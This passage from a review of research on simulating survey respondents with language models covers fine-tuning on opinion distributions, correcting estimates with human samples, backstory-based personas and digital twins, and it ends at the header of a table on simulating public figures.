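D(p‖q) = Σ_k p_k log(p_k / q_k).

This equals the sum −Σ p_k log q_k from the income example, minus a quantity that depends only on people's answers, so lowering one lowers the other. Suppose that 60 percent of a group supports a policy, 30 percent opposes it and 10 percent is unsure. Here are two invented predictions.

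| | Support | Oppose | Unsure | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | |
| Prediction that nearly omits "unsure" | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.146 |
| Prediction that understates opposition | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.023 |

The loss in the second row is 0.6 log(0.60/0.69) + 0.3 log(0.30/0.30) + 0.1 log(0.10/0.01), or −0.084 + 0 + 0.230. Both predictions overstate support by 9 points, so they have the same total variation distance from the real answers. But the loss is more than six times as large when those points come from the smallest group. As the predicted probability of "unsure" approaches zero, the loss grows without limit. A model trained on this loss therefore can't do well by ignoring an answer that a minority gives.

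The formula does not depend on the order of the options. Suh and colleagues also tried training directly on earth mover's distance, which does depend on the order, and got about the same distance on test questions.

Training on the full distribution of a group's answers helps much more than training only on its most common answer. With Llama-2-7B on OpinionQA, a persona prompt had an average distance of 0.173. Training on the most common answers reduced this to 0.163, while training on the full distributions reduced it to 0.106. Repeating each answer in the training data in proportion to its popularity worked nearly as well (0.107 with 100 copies per question), but required many more training examples.

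### New questions, surveys and groups

The next table shows the average earth mover's distance for four base models, with an interview-style persona prompt and after fine-tuning.

| Model | OpinionQA, prompt | OpinionQA, fine-tuned | General Social Survey, prompt | General Social Survey, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
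| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

On OpinionQA, fine-tuning Llama-3-70B closed 57 percent of the gap between a uniform guess (0.178) and a second human sample (0.031), while the best prompt closed 27 percent. On the General Social Survey, where the gap runs from 0.208 to 0.033, the figures were 64 and 27 percent. So the gains from training on one organization's polls carried over to another's. A fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters also did better than a prompted one with 70 billion, which makes fine-tuning attractive for anyone who can't run a large model.

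The improvement extended to groups outside the training data. SubPOP has no age groups, but fine-tuning on it still reduced the distance between Llama-2-7B's answers and those of Americans aged 18 to 29 from 0.185 to 0.096. Averaged over all the new groups, training closed 43 percent of the gap between the persona prompt and a second human sample, compared with 47 percent for the groups in the training data. It closed less of the gap for some small groups, such as Orthodox Christians (30 percent).

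These gains could have come from better guesses about Americans in general rather than about each group. Suh and colleagues therefore compared each group's real answers with the model's answers for other groups, much like shuffling the personas. Real people's answers differ more the further apart they are in education. The fine-tuned model's answers showed the same pattern across six levels of education, although only two had been in its training data. The model's answers before fine-tuning did not. This is good evidence of fidelity, because extra variety alone would not make the model's answers for postgraduates match real postgraduates' answers best.

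Some of the benefit of fine-tuning can nevertheless come from making the model's answers more varied, especially when the starting model is instruction-tuned. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small instruction-tuned Llama model on OpinionQA's overall answer distributions, without dividing respondents into groups. On questions the model had not seen, the average distance to the human distributions fell from 0.22 to 0.13 after training. But choosing one better temperature for all questions achieved more than half of this improvement, reducing the distance to 0.17, without teaching the model anything about opinions. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) used no human data. It trained 12 models to sample from mathematical distributions, which also improved their sampling from new distributions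 described in ordinary language. A fair test of survey training would therefore compare the survey-trained model with one that has already learned to sample properly.

### Training on experiments

In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on individuals' answers. Their dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 American experiments. In one experiment, for example, participants read that few young adults have savings, then rated how worried they were about the economy. The model receives a participant's demographics, the text they read and the question, and has to predict their answer.

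The researchers compared two training methods. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each participant's real answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of demographically different people who answered the same question differently. It trains the model to prefer the first person's answer over the second's when the prompt describes the first person.

The table shows the results on 40 experiments that were not in the training data. Accuracy gives partial credit for near misses, and distance is earth mover's distance on a scale from 0 to 1.

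| | Accuracy for individuals (%) | Distance for groups |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 61.2 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4o | 72.9 | 0.174 |
| GPT-4o with five example answers | 73.2 | 0.161 |
| Qwen2.5-14B before training | 72.9 | 0.205 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, supervised | 69.5 | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, contrasts | 74.0 | 0.181 |
| Resampled participants | | 0.125 |

Supervised training reduced the distance by 26 percent but made predictions for individuals less accurate. The lower accuracy isn't necessarily a fault, because a model can match the distribution better and still score worse on individuals. If people's answers are spread evenly over a seven-point scale, always predicting 4 is 71 percent accurate, while drawing answers from the true distribution is only 62 percent accurate. Training on contrasts gave the most accurate individual predictions but improved the distributions less. The best training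 method therefore depends on whether researchers need accurate predictions for individuals or for groups.

The fine-tuned model beats GPT-4o by 13 percent, but by only 6 percent when GPT-4o has examples in its prompt. GPT-4o is also well behind today's best models, so the comparison is weak evidence that training a small model still beats prompting a strong one.

Predictions were much better when the model had trained on part of the same experiment. When Kolluri and colleagues held back a quarter of the experimental conditions, supervised training reduced Llama-3-8B's distance from 0.219 to 0.077, below the 0.090 for resampled participants. Holding back a quarter of the outcome questions gave a distance of 0.125. Many experimental treatments change people's answers only slightly, so the model may have done well on new conditions by repeating how participants in the other conditions answered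 the same question. Copying those answers directly would be a useful baseline.

When researchers screen hypotheses, the difference between conditions matters more than the distribution within each one. An error of 0.151 on a 0-to-1 scale is larger than many treatment effects, so the predicted effect is reliable only if the model makes nearly the same error in both conditions.

### How much data is enough

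The answer depends on what the training is meant to fix. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, studied only the spread of answers. They measured the probability that two answers from the same group match, Σ p_k², where p_k is the share of answers that choose option k. They then divided the model's figure by the human one, so a ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary too little. For example, if people split 70 to 30, two of their answers match with probability 0.49 + 0.09, or 0.58. If the model splits 95 to 5, two of its answers match with probability 0.905, and the ratio is 1.56.

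Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on three surveys. Before training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After training on more than about 3,000 individual answers, the median was within 10 percent of 1 for every model and survey. But very small training sets could make a model worse. Qwen3.5-2B, which started with the most realistic spread, reached a ratio of 2.22 on the General Social Survey before it recovered.

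They also proved that the two matching probabilities never differ by more than the square root of the KL divergence. The spread of the model's answers therefore has to approach the human spread as the loss that Suh and colleagues use approaches zero. But a model can match the human spread without matching the human answers. If it splits 30 to 70 when people split 70 to 30, it has the right spread but the wrong majority. So 3,000 answers may be enough for realistic variety but not enough for the model to match the share of people who give each answer.

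In Suh and colleagues' experiments, fidelity improved slowly after the first gains. Training on a random quarter of SubPOP, about 17,500 pairs, gave 72 to 78 percent of the improvement from the whole dataset. Distances kept falling as they added the rest, but by extrapolation Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data to get from 0.096 to 0.07. That is still more than twice the distance of a second human sample.

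Kolluri and colleagues found that the gains from adding people to the same experiments leveled off sooner, at about 10 percent of the participants, or roughly 190 people per experiment. They suggest that larger models might continue to improve. In SubPOP, each group has only one distribution per question, so more data means more questions or more groups. Together, these results suggest that a wide range of questions helps more than a very large sample for each one, although the two studies used different models and kinds of data.

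### Training across countries

Fine-tuning can also make answers less varied. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) used World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries, each described in about 60 words covering demographics, religion, trust in others and broad values. The models trained on 15 questions and predicted the same kinds of respondents' answers to six others. The next table shows exact matches, the ratio of the simulated standard deviation to the human one, and earth mover's distance in steps of the answer scale. The last two are averages over countries and questions.

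| Model | Exact matches (%) | Spread ratio | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 50.3 | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 49.7 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Tulu 3 70B, trained on contrasts | 57.9 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 38.4 | 0.73 | 1.01 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, supervised | 52.9 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained on contrasts | 53.0 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

Training Tulu 3, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1, on the survey gave it the highest accuracy of any model in the study, including newer models not trained on the survey, such as GPT-5.4-mini, which matched 51.0 percent of answers. But always giving the most common answer to each question matched 52.6 percent, and giving each country's most common answer matched 63.2 percent, though this baseline has the advantage of using the test answers. The trained model's answers had half the spread of human answers overall. In Nigeria they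 had only 11 percent of the human spread, compared with 70 to 87 percent in Western, rich and democratic countries. The base model, without survey training, matched the distributions of human answers at least as well as the trained model.

This seems to contradict Skobelev and colleagues, but the two studies trained their models and measured the answers differently. Skobelev and colleagues used supervised training and recorded the probability of every option. Ziaei fine-tuned the largest model on contrasts, which reward picking the right answer for one person over reproducing a group's spread. Ziaei also recorded only each model's most likely answer, which would understate the spread even for a perfect model. This measurement doesn't fully explain the low spread, because sampling from the fine-tuned Tulu model at a temperature of 1 changed only 3.7 percent of its answers and raised the spread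 ratio from 0.50 to 0.51. The training had therefore concentrated most of the probability on single answers.

Restoring the spread afterward was difficult. Ziaei tried reinforcement learning with a reward based on the distribution of answers, and the Qwen model's spread ratio fell to 0.21. Mixing in answers from a model without survey training worked better. On a separate part of the test data, it raised the ratio from 0.51 to 0.62 and lowered the distance from 0.54 to 0.51, but the answers for Nigeria still had only 36 percent of the human spread.

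### Side effects

Training a model on answers from a few groups can also change its answers for other groups. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) asked models to answer as 63 types of people from China, Slovakia and the United States, rating how important God is in their lives from 1 to 10. They then trained the Polish model Bielik-11B on the five types whose ratings it had matched worst, all American, using 1,180 answers to questions unrelated to religion.

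The distance fell by an average of 17 percent for those five types and by 10 percent for Slovaks, whose answers resemble Americans'. It rose by 50 percent for Chinese people, who mostly consider God unimportant, and the five worst-matched types were now all older Chinese people. The adapter had apparently learned to give higher numbers for everyone. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the same procedure increased the distance for the five Chinese target types by 14 percent.

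The study tests only one question, and it trained on each type's most common answer, which Suh and colleagues found to be a poor target. But the average over the 58 types that were not training targets did not change significantly in either model, so a researcher who looked only at that average would have missed the damage. SubPOP has the same number of examples for every group, which may help prevent such damage, since a shift that suits one group then raises the loss for others.

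Training can also weaken unrelated abilities. Jo trained the small Llama model on *Family Feud*, a game show in which 100 people answer questions such as "Besides books, name something people read". The model became better at predicting the range of answers and still responded coherently to other tasks, but it lost some of its ability to write creatively. An adapter leaves the original model available for other tasks, so this loss matters mainly when the simulated respondents have to do more than choose an option, such as explain themselves in an interview.

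### Correcting an estimate instead of the model

If the goal is a single number, such as the share of a population that supports a policy, human answers can correct the simulation's estimate without any training. This form of rectification is called prediction-powered inference. Suppose a simulation of a large population estimates support at 70 percent. The researcher also asks 100 real people and simulates the same 100. If 55 percent of the people support the policy and the simulation gives 68 percent, the simulation is 13 points too high for this sample. Subtracting those 13 points from the original 70 percent gives a corrected estimate of 57 percent.

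The general formula has a weight, λ, for how much to rely on the simulation:

estimate = λ × (simulated average for the population) + (human average − λ × simulated average for the same people).

With λ = 1, the estimate is 70 + 55 − 68 = 57. With λ = 0, the simulation isn't used, and the estimate is the human average of 55. The correction works if the 100 people are a random sample of the population, because the simulation's error should then be about the same for them as for the population.

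Rectification makes an estimate more precise than the human answers alone only if the simulation can predict which people give which answers. Let ρ be the correlation across people between simulated and real answers. If the simulated population is very large and λ has its best value, the variance of the estimate is (1 − ρ²) times that of the human average. Peng and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.20 for digital twins. At that correlation, 100 human answers with rectification give the same precision as about 104 without it, and at a correlation of 0.35 they match about 114. Setting λ to 1 regardless of the correlation can make the estimate less precise than using the human answers alone. If the simulated and real answers have the same spread and a correlation of 0.20, 100 human answers then give the precision of only about 63, because the simulation adds more variance than it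 removes.

In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested this on three questions, about what people had eaten the day before, their standard of living and the Supreme Court. They used four fairly small models and 100 human answers per question. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true value, and how much the corrected simulation added to the effective number of human answers.

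| Simulation | Error, uncorrected (%) | Error, corrected (%) | Added sample size (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on earlier answers from the same survey | 34.7 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Fine-tuned on SubPOP | 86.2 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Demographic persona | 55.6 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Persona written from past answers | 50.8 | 5.4 | 6.9 |

The correction removed most of the error from all four simulations, mainly by relying on the human answers. The formula gave the simulations average weights of only 0.15, 0.30 and 0.05 for the three questions, so the corrected estimates were close to what the 100 people had answered. The largest gain for any question, 14 percent, was like having 14 more respondents. When Krsteski and colleagues fixed λ at 1, they lost 32 to 43 percent of the effective sample on average, about what the calculation above predicts for weak simulations. The SubPOP model's poor result comes mostly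 from the diet question, where its uncorrected error was 181 percent, evidently because training on opinion polls doesn't prepare a model to estimate calories.

A single correction also shifts every group's estimate by the same amount. On the diet question, it reduced the error for six of the seven groups that Krsteski and colleagues report, but raised it for women from 4.6 to 7.3 percent. The correction changes only the estimate and leaves each simulated answer as it was, so it doesn't help a researcher who wants to ask the simulated people a follow-up question.

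### Dividing a small sample

A researcher can't use the same answers both to train a model and to correct it. The model will do unusually well on people whose answers it was trained on, so its errors on them understate its errors on everyone else. Krsteski and colleagues split 1,000 human answers to the diet question between training and correction in five ways. The error was lowest with 200 answers for training and 800 for correction. Using more for training increased the effective sample size but made the estimate more biased and less certain. They recommend keeping 60 to 80 percent of the answers for correction, and training on all of them only if the simulated respondents themselves are the goal. The best split will depend on the survey, and this experiment covers only one question.

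Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, looked at more than averages. They used a South Korean survey from May 2020 in which 1,466 people judged the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19, half of them false. The researchers treated 74 respondents as a pilot study and tried to simulate the other 1,392. They calculated a discernment score for each person, the average rating of true claims minus the average rating of false ones, and tested three kinds of fidelity:

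- Structural fidelity is whether traits such as age or faith in intuition have the same relationship with discernment as in the real data. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and uses the same formula as Huang and Lee's kappa.
- Marginal fidelity is whether the distribution of discernment scores matches, measured as earth mover's distance.
- Individual fidelity is the correlation across people between real and simulated scores.

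| Method | Structural (higher is better) | Marginal (lower is better) | Individual (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt, all claims at once | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Persona prompt, one claim at a time | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| With five pilot respondents as examples, all claims at once | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| With examples, one claim at a time | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuned, writes its rating as text | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
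| Fine-tuned, with an added classifier | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The best method fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the pilot and added a small classifier to choose among the ratings. Without the classifier, the same training did worse than simply asking the model about one claim at a time, so the way a fine-tuned model gives its answers can matter as much as the training. The pilot contained up to 2,664 answers, close to the 3,000 at which Skobelev and colleagues' models reached a realistic spread. But Choi and colleagues drew only one pilot, and another 74 people might have produced a different ranking of the methods. The best model also exaggerated the relationships between traits and discernment by about 28 percent and worked less well for some demographic groups.

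Rectification had mixed results. The real average rating was 2.04 for false claims and 3.13 for true ones. The basic persona prompt gave 1.77 and 3.45, and rectification improved these to 2.12 and 3.08. For prompts that were already accurate, it sometimes made the estimate worse. After rectification, the estimates from all four prompts were within 0.02 of one another, which suggests that they mostly reflected the averages of the 74 pilot respondents, including any sampling error.

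The correction needs human answers that the model wasn't trained on. The fine-tuned version without the classifier gave false claims an average rating of 1.57, almost half a point too low, and correcting it with the pilot answers it had trained on raised this only to 1.58. Without correction, the version with the classifier gave averages of 2.01 and 3.23, about as accurate overall as the corrected prompts. It also produced ratings for each of the 1,392 people, which a researcher could use to study who believes false claims, while rectification produced only the averages.

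## How is a whole character simulated, and how much of a real person does it capture?

Character simulation gives a model a description of one individual at a time, ranging from a paragraph to the length of a novella. The source of the description determines what researchers can test. Comparisons with real people show that simulations capture something of the individual, but much less than the length of the descriptions might suggest.

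| Source of the character | Real counterpart | What researchers can test |
|---|---|---|
| Life story written by a model | None | Whether many characters together answer like a population |
| A person's earlier answers or interview | That person | Each answer to a new question, and who answers higher or lower than others |
| A public figure's interviews | That person | Whether the answers agree with what the figure said in later interviews |
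| Purchases or reviews | That person | Preferences among products, and how much tastes vary between people |
| Invented description | None | Whether the character fits the description, and whether many together resemble a population |

### Life stories written by a base model

Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, introduced Anthology, a way to simulate survey respondents without collecting anyone's biography. It has four stages:

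1. A base model responds to the request "Tell me about yourself" at a temperature of 1, which produced about 10,000 stories. One narrator is in their sixties, grew up hungry in the backwoods and had a mother who couldn't resist buying roses the day before payday.
2. With a story in its prompt, the model answers demographic questions several times each. Few stories mention every attribute, so this gives each character a probability of being in each age group, income band and so on.
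3. Software matches the characters to the people who took the real survey, and adds each person's actual demographics to the matched story.
4. The model answers the survey as the character, one question after another, with its earlier answers kept in the prompt.

The match between respondent i and character j in the third stage depends on

w_ij = Π_l P(character j has respondent i's value of attribute l).

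For example, if a character is a woman with probability 0.9, over 65 with probability 0.7 and a Republican with probability 0.5, its match with a Republican woman over 65 is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.315. The software can use each story only once or let several respondents share the story that fits them best. Sharing gave more accurate answers in all six comparisons, probably because there were too few stories to give everyone a good match of their own.

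Moon and colleagues used base models because instruction-tuned ones wrote short, evasive stories. They tested Anthology on six to eight questions from each of three American Trends Panel surveys. The table shows the average earth mover's distance for Anthology with shared stories and for the better of two demographic prompts, followed in the last column by the distance between two random halves of the human sample.

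| Survey | Llama-3-70B, demographics | Llama-3-70B, stories | Mixtral-8x22B, demographics | Mixtral-8x22B, stories | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and medicine, 2016 | 0.238 | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.247 | 0.057 |
| Politics, 2021 | 0.348 | 0.313 | 0.359 | 0.392 | 0.091 |
| AI and human enhancement, 2021 | 0.296 | 0.288 | 0.237 | 0.320 | 0.081 |

With Llama, the stories closed only 4 to 14 percent of the gap between the demographic prompt and the human figure. With Mixtral, they did worse than a short demographic biography on two of the three surveys. Having the model write each story to fit a given set of demographics beat the biography on one of those two surveys but not the other, so the researchers' claim that Anthology did better on every measure is too strong.

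Matching the stories to respondents clearly mattered. When the researchers assigned stories at random, Llama's distance on the 2016 survey rose to 0.270, worse than with either demographic prompt. A life story that doesn't fit the demographics attached to it seems to be worse than no story.

### More, longer and more consistent stories

In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) replaced the single request with an interview. A base model answers open questions from an American oral-history project, and a second, instruction-tuned model rejects answers that contradict earlier ones or drift into something else, such as computer code. The researchers then changed one feature of the resulting stories at a time, using one model, Mistral-Small, and a survey on how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them.

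Increasing the number of stories from 2,500 to 41,000 brought the simulated answers closer to people's, especially for Democrats. Interviews of one, two, five and ten questions gave stories averaging 598, 887, 1,481 and 2,107 words, and the answers also got closer as the stories got longer. Rejecting inconsistent answers reduced the distance between simulated and real answers by 41 percent for Democrats and 54 percent for Republicans.

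Kang and colleagues conclude that a detailed, coherent life story helps a model answer as a real member of a group would. But the filter removes stray code and repeated questions as well as contradictions, so some of its benefit may come from cleaner text rather than greater coherence. Having more stories also makes it easier to find a good demographic match, even if no single character is more lifelike.

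The stories did help with questions that demographic prompts handled badly. In a Pew survey, Democrats rated Democrats 1.63 points higher on traits such as morality and intelligence than Republicans did. Prompted with a list of demographics, Mistral-Small produced a gap of only 0.05 points. Anthology's stories raised this to 1.00 and the interviews to 1.02. With Mixtral, the interviews made a bigger difference, raising the gap from 0.71 to 1.26.

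Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, applied the method to behavior. In a dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum of money to give another. In an earlier human study, Democrats gave fellow Democrats 0.66 more than they gave Republicans, and Republicans favored their own party by 0.65. With life stories, Qwen-2.5-72B produced similar gaps of 0.72 and 0.73. With a demographic list, the gaps were 1.66 and 0.26. But in one trust game, Mistral-Small came closer to Democrats' real favoritism with a short biography than with a life story.

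In *User Simulation via Language Models*, a dissertation that brings this work together, Kang (2026) argues that many reported failures of simulation come from asking instruction-tuned models to play a role. The results above fit that view but don't establish it, because the comparisons mostly hold the base model fixed and change the prompt.

*Anamnesis* (Yu, Suh and colleagues, 2026) turned the method into an open-source web platform with 35,000 ready-made stories. A user writes a questionnaire and chooses a target population and a language model, and each selected character completes the survey. On the same three Pew surveys, using the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the stories closed 41 to 50 percent of the gap between the better demographic prompt and the human figure. The gain was far larger than in the 2024 test, perhaps because the platform uses the longer interviews.

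The platform also accepts images. Yu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose captions for 49 *New Yorker* cartoons. Life stories raised the average share of simulated votes that went to people's preferred caption from 52.0 to 59.8 percent. Yu and colleagues present the platform as a way to try out questionnaires and say that it does not replace studies with human participants.

### Invented characters

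A researcher can also skip the life story and just describe someone, such as a talkative and anxious accountant. The easiest test is whether the character behaves as described, but a caricature can pass it. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) compared characters described as high in a personality trait with those described as low in it. With Qwen3-32B, the two groups differed by an average of 13.7 standard deviations. Two bell-shaped distributions barely overlap at a gap of 4, so these characters were caricatures.

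Populations of characters were no more human-like when the model followed the description less closely. MiniMax-M2-Her mostly didn't follow its instructions, and the gap between its groups was only 1.1 standard deviations, but its characters covered less of the human range than any other model's. Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B for role-play reduced the gap to 9.6 standard deviations but also narrowed the range of characters.

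Adding detail may not help either. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that personas with more attributes behaved less diversely. Longer stories may avoid this problem because they include incidental details that don't point to any one stereotype, while a long list of attributes may give the model more labels to exaggerate.

### Building a twin from 500 answers

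To build and test a digital twin, researchers need a lot of information about one person and some answers they can hold back. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) collected both from 2,058 American adults. Participants answered 500 questions in three online sessions, then repeated 88 of them in a fourth. The four sessions took an average of 2.4 hours and paid $37.

The questions included 14 on demographics, 279 on personality, 85 on cognitive abilities and 34 on economic preferences, such as how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Another 48 came from classic experiments on errors in judgment, and 40 asked whether the participant would buy a product at a given price. Toubia and colleagues held back the last two groups, the 88 questions that participants later answered again. They put the other 412 questions and one participant's answers in the prompt as text, then had GPT-4.1-mini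 answer the held-back questions as that person.

The twins were 71.7 percent accurate, with partial credit for near misses. Random guessing scored 59.2 percent and people's own repeated answers scored 81.7 percent, so the twins closed 56 percent of the gap between the two. Changing the model, format or instructions gave scores between 67.9 and 71.9 percent.

Many of the twins' errors went in the same direction. When asked how many African countries are in the United Nations, 98.8 percent of the twins correctly answered 54. Seeing a high or low number first shifts people's guesses, but it had almost no room to affect the twins because nearly all of them gave the correct answer. About 45 percent of participants refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried a 5 percent risk of death but prevented a flu with a 10 percent risk, compared with only 4 percent of the twins. About 45 percent of participants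 supported more deportations, while 74 percent of the twins opposed them.

Collecting so many answers is slow, so *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) instead builds twins from an existing socio-economic panel, whose members have answered hundreds of questions in repeated surveys. Many companies hold similar data on their customers.

### Nineteen new studies

The first test used famous experiments, which could have been in the model's training data. Peng and colleagues therefore invited the participants back between April and June 2025 for 19 further studies, some with newly designed materials. The topics included hiring algorithms, luxury goods, privacy and misinformation. 1,784 people took part, averaging seven or eight studies each, and the researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance.

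Each twin's prompt now contained all the earlier data, about 128,000 characters, and GPT-4.1 answered the version of each question that the person had seen. The table compares these twins with the simpler alternatives.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full file | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic attributes | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| No description | 0.734 | 0.08 |
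| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The difference in accuracy between the full file and demographics alone is not statistically significant. The file helped rank people, raising the correlation from 0.15 to 0.20, which is still weak. Even with no description, the model reached 0.08, because some participants saw different versions of a question and the model reacted to the differences.

The correlation between twins and people was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes and clearly positive for 97. It tended to be higher on cognitive tasks and questions about technology, and lower on politics and questions where one answer looks more respectable. Setting the temperature to zero raised the average correlation to 0.23, the highest of any setup. GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro didn't do better, nor did Centaur, a model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments.

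A summary of about 13,000 characters, which replaced the raw answers with personality scores and their percentile ranks, did about as well as the full file. But in Toubia and colleagues' earlier test, a summary scored 3.7 points below the full text. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) argues from such mixed results that how a person's answers are organized matters, as well as how many of them the prompt keeps.

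### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the twins' errors. They describe five.

Insufficient individuation means that the twins stay too close to the model's default. On a 0-to-1 scale, a twin's answer was on average 0.175 away from the answer the model gave with no description, but 0.252 away from its human counterpart's. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The distance comparison is rather harsh, because participants in Twin-2K-500 differed from their own earlier answers by about 0.18 when asked again. Even an excellent twin might therefore be closer to the default than to its human counterpart.

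The second distortion is stereotyping. The full twins were much closer to twins built from demographics alone, at a distance of only 0.132, than to the real people. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that the model relies on demographics and makes too little use of the rest of the file. That is plausible, but both sets of twins also share the same model's defaults, which would make them similar even without stereotyping.

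Representation bias means that some people get better twins than others. For example, the twins were more accurate for participants with higher incomes, those with more education, and political moderates.

Ideological bias shifts the twins' average answers. They accepted hiring by algorithm more readily than their human counterparts did, so a company testing an AI hiring tool on twins would overestimate how readily people would accept it. The twins also rated targeted advertising as less intrusive, and expressed more trust in other people and more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare.

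Finally, the twins were too rational and knew too much. When a shop adds an option that is clearly worse than one of its existing products, people become more likely to choose that existing product. This is called the attraction effect, and the twins didn't show it.

These distortions are hard to predict. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly academics and managers, to predict the results of five of the experiments for both humans and twins. The effect on humans was within the predictions' margin of error in all five experiments, but the effect on twins was outside it in three.

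### What the twins miss

A correlation of 0.20 could mean that the file contains little information about the new questions, that the model uses it badly or that people's answers are mostly noise. To test the first explanation, Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees, to predict each outcome from the same files. XGBoost learned from other participants' answers to the same question. Even with 650 people in its training data, its average correlation stayed below 0.29, so the files contain limited information about these outcomes. The twins matched the correlation XGBoost reached when trained on about 180 people, which is impressive because they had seen no answers to the question. On accuracy, they matched XGBoost trained on only about 75 people.

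Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, examined the third explanation with the repeated answers in Twin-2K-500. They split the answer of person p to question i into four parts:

y_pi = m_i + a_p + b_pi + e_pi.

Here m_i is the average answer to the question, a_p is how far above or below average this person generally answers, b_pi is the person's lasting reaction to this particular question, and e_pi is noise that changes from one occasion to the next. Suppose the average interest in a new streaming service is 3 on a seven-point scale. Someone who usually answers half a point above average but dislikes subscriptions might answer 3 + 0.5 − 2 + 0.5 = 2, where the last 0.5 comes from a good mood.

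Of the variance left after removing the question averages, 38.8 percent is noise, 6.4 percent comes from people's general tendencies and 54.8 percent from their reactions to particular questions. The twins recovered about a third of the general tendencies but only about a tenth of the particular reactions. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 percent of those reactions, so most of what the twins miss is a real and lasting part of the person.

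In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues studied, predicting that each person would give the average answer of the other participants was more accurate than using the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. This baseline requires human answers to the same question, which a researcher using digital twins may not have.

The twins do contain some individual information. In data from the 19 studies, they explained 4.4 percent of the variance in how people departed from the average. When Ahn and colleagues shuffled the twins among the participants 10,000 times, the figure never exceeded 0.04 percent. In Twin-2K-500, most of the information concerned political views. The particular reactions the twins recovered explained 13.4 percent of the variance on ten policy questions, but 0.4 percent on 29 other questions. The files include party and ideology, which bear directly on policies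 such as deportation but are little help in predicting how someone will judge a gamble.

The model also leaves some of the file's information unused. A simple regression trained on other people's answers explained 9.0 percent of the variance in the 19 studies and 15.4 percent in Twin-2K-500, compared with 4.4 and 5.3 percent for the twins. Fine-tuning made the twins' answers vary more like a human population's, but they matched the individual participants less closely. When Peng and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the participants' earlier answers, the spread of its answers rose from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread, while the variance explained by the particular reactions it recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percent.

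Digital twins built from people's own writing have similar problems. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could answer personality questionnaires as the author of a text would. Many setups had a low average error because their answers stayed close to the average person's scores. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits.

This limits how much the twins can reduce the need for human data. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 12 behavioral studies from Twin-2K-500 and found that twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which people differed from the average. Newer models and more detailed files on each person improved some scores but didn't reliably reduce the number of human answers needed for a precise estimate.

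### Public figures

Public figures have often given interviews for years, so researchers can compare a simulation's answers with the person's own. For *InterviewSim*, Li, Venkit and colleagues (2026) collected 11,464 hours of interviews with 1,000 actors, athletes, scientists and others, and split them into 671,424 question-and-answer pairs. They used the oldest 80 percent of each person's interviews to build the simulation and the newest 20 percent to test it.

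The main test covered 100 people with especially long records. GPT-4.1 simulated each person from a name alone, a Wikipedia profile, the 100 past answers most relevant to the question, or 1,000 past answers in date order. Three other language models rated how similar the simulated answer was to the real one, from 1 to 5, and judged whether it contradicted known facts about the person. They also inferred personality traits from the simulated and real answers. The table averages the three judges' scores. The last column shows scores on a multiple-choice test of facts from the interviews, which needs no judge.

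| Information in the prompt | Similarity (1–5) | Contradictions (%) | Personality match (%) | Facts correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
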